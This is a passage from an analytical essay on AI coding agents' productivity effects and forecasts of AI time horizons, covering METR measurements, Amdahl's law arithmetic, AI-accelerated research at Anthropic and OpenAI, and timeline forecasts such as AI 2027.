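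That kind of selection can hide a real benefit. Suppose a developer has three one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for one but make no difference to the others. AI would save her half an hour out of three hours, or 17 percent. If she keeps that one task out of the trial because she wants to be sure of having AI for it, the trial will measure no saving.

Developers in the first trial, run by METR, had just used the tools when they estimated the effect, and they were wrong by 39 percentage points. That is a reason to be cautious about surveys of people who use agents, even though daily users know things that outsiders don't. OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with its latest internal model or with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, and 27 chose the latest model, according to Infobae. In a separate survey, the median researcher was willing to give up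 40 percent of their team's staff to keep frontier coding agents for three months.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, while releases of finished software rose by 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the upper end, developers were therefore producing more than twice as much coding activity per release.

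Some of the extra activity may have little value, because agents can make many small changes where a person would have made one. Some may improve the releases, which a count of releases wouldn't show. Downloads are also an imperfect measure, since they depend on how many people want the software. But if agents had removed the main obstacle to finishing software, releases should have risen by much more than 30 percent.

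### When part of the job takes no time

A large gain in coding can become a small gain in output. Suppose a job takes ten hours and an agent does 80 percent of it instantly. The person still has two hours of work, so the whole job can go at most five times as fast.

If *f* is the share of the job that speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, then:

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

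Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the idea to computers with several processors. When the agent's share takes no time at all, the limit depends only on what remains:

| Share of a ten-hour job that takes no time | Time left | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours | 2 times |
| 80% | 2 hours | 5 times |
| 90% | 1 hour | 10 times |
| 95% | 30 minutes | 20 times |

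Automating a given share of a job speeds it up more when most of the job is already automated. In a ten-hour job, going from nothing to 50 percent automated doubles the speed by saving five hours, while going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it by saving only half an hour.

The same formula applies to the study of software releases. If coding had become 2.8 times as fast and everything else had stayed the same, 30 percent more releases would imply that coding had been about 36 percent of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. The real share could be very different, because the 2.8 comes from the highest estimate, a 180 percent increase in activity, and more activity isn't the same as faster coding. But a share of about a third is plausible for work that also includes planning, review and talking to users.

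The fivefold limit also assumes that the agent's work is right. Suppose the agent takes on the eight-hour part of the same ten-hour job and succeeds 35 percent of the time, as OpenAI's agents did on tasks of four to eight hours. The person spends an hour checking the result and, if it is wrong, redoes that part from scratch. The job then takes an average of 2 + 1 + 0.65 × 8 = 8.2 hours, which is about 1.2 times as fast as working without the agent. The gain may be larger, since a failed attempt often contains something usable, but it would shrink if checking took more than an hour.

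Running more agents helps only until people run out of attention to give them. In October, OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per person each day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. More than two-thirds of them ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. If every job needs two hours of a person's time, a researcher can complete only four in an eight-hour day, whether she runs four agents or 16.

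OpenAI expects its bottlenecks to shift to the work that is hardest to automate, which would take up more and more of researchers' time. Computing power could also limit progress. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company had much more computing power than in 2025, so the record can't be credited to agents alone.

Some bottlenecks have already eased. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its office hours. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Agents are well suited to diagnosing broken experiments because the researcher can see at once whether the repair worked.

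Choosing what to work on has changed less. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. That share reflects what researchers delegate, and they may not have tried to delegate much planning. But in interviews for the November report, pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, as Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his or her own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

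## Forecasts of when AI will handle longer assignments

The simplest forecast assumes that time horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate. The wait until agents can handle a task of a given length is then:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target length / present horizon)

In spring 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A person works about 167 hours in a month, so the horizon would need to double 3.4 more times from 16 hours for agents to have an even chance of finishing a month-long task. That would take 12 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or 24 months at the seven-month doubling time METR calculated for the whole period since 2019.

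Agents take longer to reach an 80% success rate because they start from a shorter horizon. Starting from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, a little below Naam's figure for Mythos Preview, they would need 21 or 40 months. The table also shows the calculation for METR's November estimate of about a working week. The eight-hour figure assumes that the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

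| Present horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% (spring 2026) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3.1 hours at 80% (spring 2026) | 5.8 | 21 months | 40 months |
| 40 hours at 50% (autumn 2026) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 8 hours at 80% (autumn 2026, assumed) | 4.4 | 16 months | 31 months |

GPT-6 Astra, one of the models with a week-long horizon, came out in September 2026. At the recent rate, by spring 2027 agents would have an even chance of completing a month-long task, and by early 2028 they would have an 80 percent chance. At the older rate, those dates would be late 2027 and spring 2029.

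Forecasts based on the older rate gave much later dates. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reported METR's extrapolation that AI might complete 167-hour tasks by 2030. The best agents' horizon had recently been about an hour, and reaching 167 hours from there takes 7.4 doublings, or more than four years at seven months each. Megan Kinniment, who worked on the study, cautioned that agents would need to be more reliable on such tasks to be useful in business, and that data shortages or other bottlenecks could slow progress.

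An error in the present horizon affects the forecast less than an error in the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a consistent error in those task times, as large as the usual spread between people, could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That would shift the forecast by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent rate.

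ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

### A month on a benchmark and a month on a job

METR bases its task times on how long newcomers to a project take. On METR's own software, its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At those ratios, a 167-hour benchmark task, about a month of work for a newcomer, would take someone who knows the project only 9 to 33 hours. Once agents can handle 167-hour tasks, the length of task they can complete would have to double another 2.3 to 4.2 times to match a month of that person's work. At the recent rate, that would take 8 to 15 more months.

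In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph requiring only 50 percent success doesn't address reliability at all. He also suspects that much of the recent improvement came from adding tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification to the models. If so, progress might not carry over to work that such tools can't check. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, which would mean that reliable agents will just take longer to arrive, but that trend covers only work that a program can score.

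Cotra says very long projects might be easier than their length suggests because they can be divided into parts. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. The parts of an eight-hour project, such as a simple browser game, also keep affecting each other. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and a team working on separate parts may finish it sooner than one person would. If long projects could be fully divided this way, agents that could consistently finish 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

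From the assumed eight hours at 80 percent, agents would reach 80 hours after 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the recent rate. Cotra doubts that the method will fully work, though, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might be a two-month task. Her colleague proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. By that measure, a year of work that a team could finish in three weeks would count as a three-week task.

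### Is progress speeding up?

Progress inside Anthropic may already be faster than the public trend. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

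The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, progress that used to take two years takes less than 13 months.

The scores include three unreleased models. Zvi points out that the scores of the public models alone could be read as one jump, at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the same pace. That may be why METR's time horizons, which cover public models, show no further acceleration this year.

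METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but considers that number very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists them and makes few contributions entirely on its own.

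The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the newest internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Amdahl's law shows how a 12-fold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. If 55 percent of the research work went 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the research overall would go about twice as fast. Even if that 55 percent became instant, the overall gain would rise only to 2.2 times. To go much faster, Anthropic would need AI to speed up the remaining work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

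Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for such access, which troubles some critics.

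The published scores also allow a lower estimate. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the organisation 80,000 Hours, describes Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4 times, at which two years of progress would take 17 months. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR hadn't relied mainly on the scores, which were just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. He may be right, but readers can't check the unpublished evidence.

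Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies, since its acceleration looks smaller against their models than against its own earlier ones. METR acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the catching-up explanation with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but became convinced of the result instead.

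The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so its scores can't show whether agents are improving faster at assignments like the monthly close. It may also miss some progress. AI's mathematics scores haven't been rising much faster than before, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its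 early-warning threshold by mid-July. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

The most dramatic forecasts assume that progress will speed up at an increasing rate. If the pace kept doubling, the next two years' worth of progress would take one year, the same amount after that would take six months, then three months, then six weeks. The total would stay under two years however many steps followed. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

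That calculation holds only if each improvement in AI brings a large enough improvement in research. METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident that it found them all.

### What could slow it down

Spending may explain more of the acceleration than METR's summary suggests. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it, according to Naam, though their analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI. METR ruled out only faster growth in training computing, so spending on experiments or staff could still have helped. The effects of spending and AI may also overlap, since a company that pays for more agents increases both. If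 spending is the main cause, progress could slow when investors stop funding such rapid growth, even if the agents continue to improve research.

Reinforcement learning may also become too expensive to expand as quickly. If it uses 1 percent of a company's training budget, spending ten times as much on it raises the whole budget by 9 percent. Once it uses half the budget, the same increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large. On this argument, the fast growth since 2024 came partly from an expansion that companies can't repeat cheaply, so the doubling time should drift back towards seven months.

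This view had some support in 2025. Greenblatt (2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning without a very large jump in ability. But horizons were already doubling faster that year, in about 135 days compared with 185 in 2024. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, shows no return to the older rate. A slowdown in 2027 remains possible, but the benchmark results offer little evidence of one during 2026.

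AI may improve more slowly at work inside companies than on benchmarks. Naam acknowledges that steady exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap after seven doublings, which would take about two years at 3.6 months each. At the rate calculated from OpenAI's records for tasks done right 80 percent of the time, closing the gap would take more than ten years. That rate is based on only two months, March and October, and changes in what researchers delegated may have lowered it.

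### What forecasters mean by "automated"

Forecasts can differ by decades because they describe different achievements. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

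On METR's tasks, agents may already have reached that point. Their 80% horizon was four hours in the spring, one doubling short of eight. In OpenAI's records, however, the 80% horizon in October was about 16 minutes, 4.9 doublings short of eight hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, OpenAI's agents would reach eight hours in spring 2028, but at the rate calculated from the records, they would take until about 2034. The forecasters' answers therefore depend heavily on whether they pictured test tasks or ordinary work.

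The panel put artificial general intelligence much later, with a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century. The institute defined it as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 20-year gap between the experts' two dates suggests that they don't expect AI to be able to do whole jobs soon after it succeeds at eight-hour tasks. They may be too cautious, since the institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

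The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, focuses its forecasts on the automation of AI research. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described a "superhuman coder" that could do any coding task done by an AI company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. According to Naam, in the scenario agents can complete tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take people more than a year by the end of 2027.

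The project's curve was superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less, agents would go from 40-hour tasks to tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year in 16 months, compared with 20 months at a steady rate. The difference would then grow quickly, because any number of doublings on this curve would fit into the first 36 months. Cotra's point about dividing long projects is one reason to expect such a curve, since later doublings should be easier if a year of work needs few skills that a month of work doesn't.

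The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast later after publishing the scenario, but in November 2026 he wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all", Mother Jones reports. He meant AI research that improves AI ever faster, which could happen even if agents couldn't run an accounts department. Mother Jones also reports that even most people in the AI safety community think the extreme risks they fear are more likely years away than months.

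OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", as quoted by The Indian Express. That description includes no required success rate or limit on how much help the researcher may have. The previous milestone, which OpenAI said it reached in September 2026, was an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

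The 50% horizon calculated from OpenAI's records was 2 hours 13 minutes in October and had been doubling about every five months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach about 23 hours by March 2028, and agents would complete half of all tasks that take three working days without help. OpenAI would need faster progress to have an AI researcher it could leave alone for weeks by then.

Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research work that Claude leads. He concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year, according to Zvi. People still supervised all the work behind those figures, so "leading" research is a lower standard than replacing the researchers. The last few percent could also take much longer than the first 26 percent, especially if people delegated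 the easiest work first.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cotra made her forecast for 2026 in January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. METR's working-week estimate in November was already at the top of that range. If she had assumed a four-month doubling time, she would have projected 40 hours by December.

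She changed her forecast in March, after Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September gives about 85 hours by the end of December, so her new guess looks slightly high. But the 40-hour figure is an estimate of "about a working week", which is too rough to distinguish 85 hours from 100.

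AI progress has been both slower and faster than Greenblatt expected. He had thought there were reasonable arguments that horizons would reach eight hours by the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was little more than two. According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Rodriguez reports that after METR's study of Anthropic, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and moved towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years.

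The accuracy of *AI 2027* depends on which part of the scenario is checked. In a discussion of *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one participant noted that the scenario's superexponential curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August, and Claude Opus 4.5 was still at 27 minutes in November. Another participant pointed out that the scenario put the top score on a software benchmark at 85% by the end of August, when the best model scored about 75%.

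By spring 2026, though, Naam's figure for Mythos Preview had reached the same four hours, only a few months late. The scenario placed AI's doubling of the pace of research in early 2027, and by METR's estimate Anthropic reached that point several months early. The forecast was least accurate on ordinary work. Naam calculates that it overestimated by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that agents can complete.
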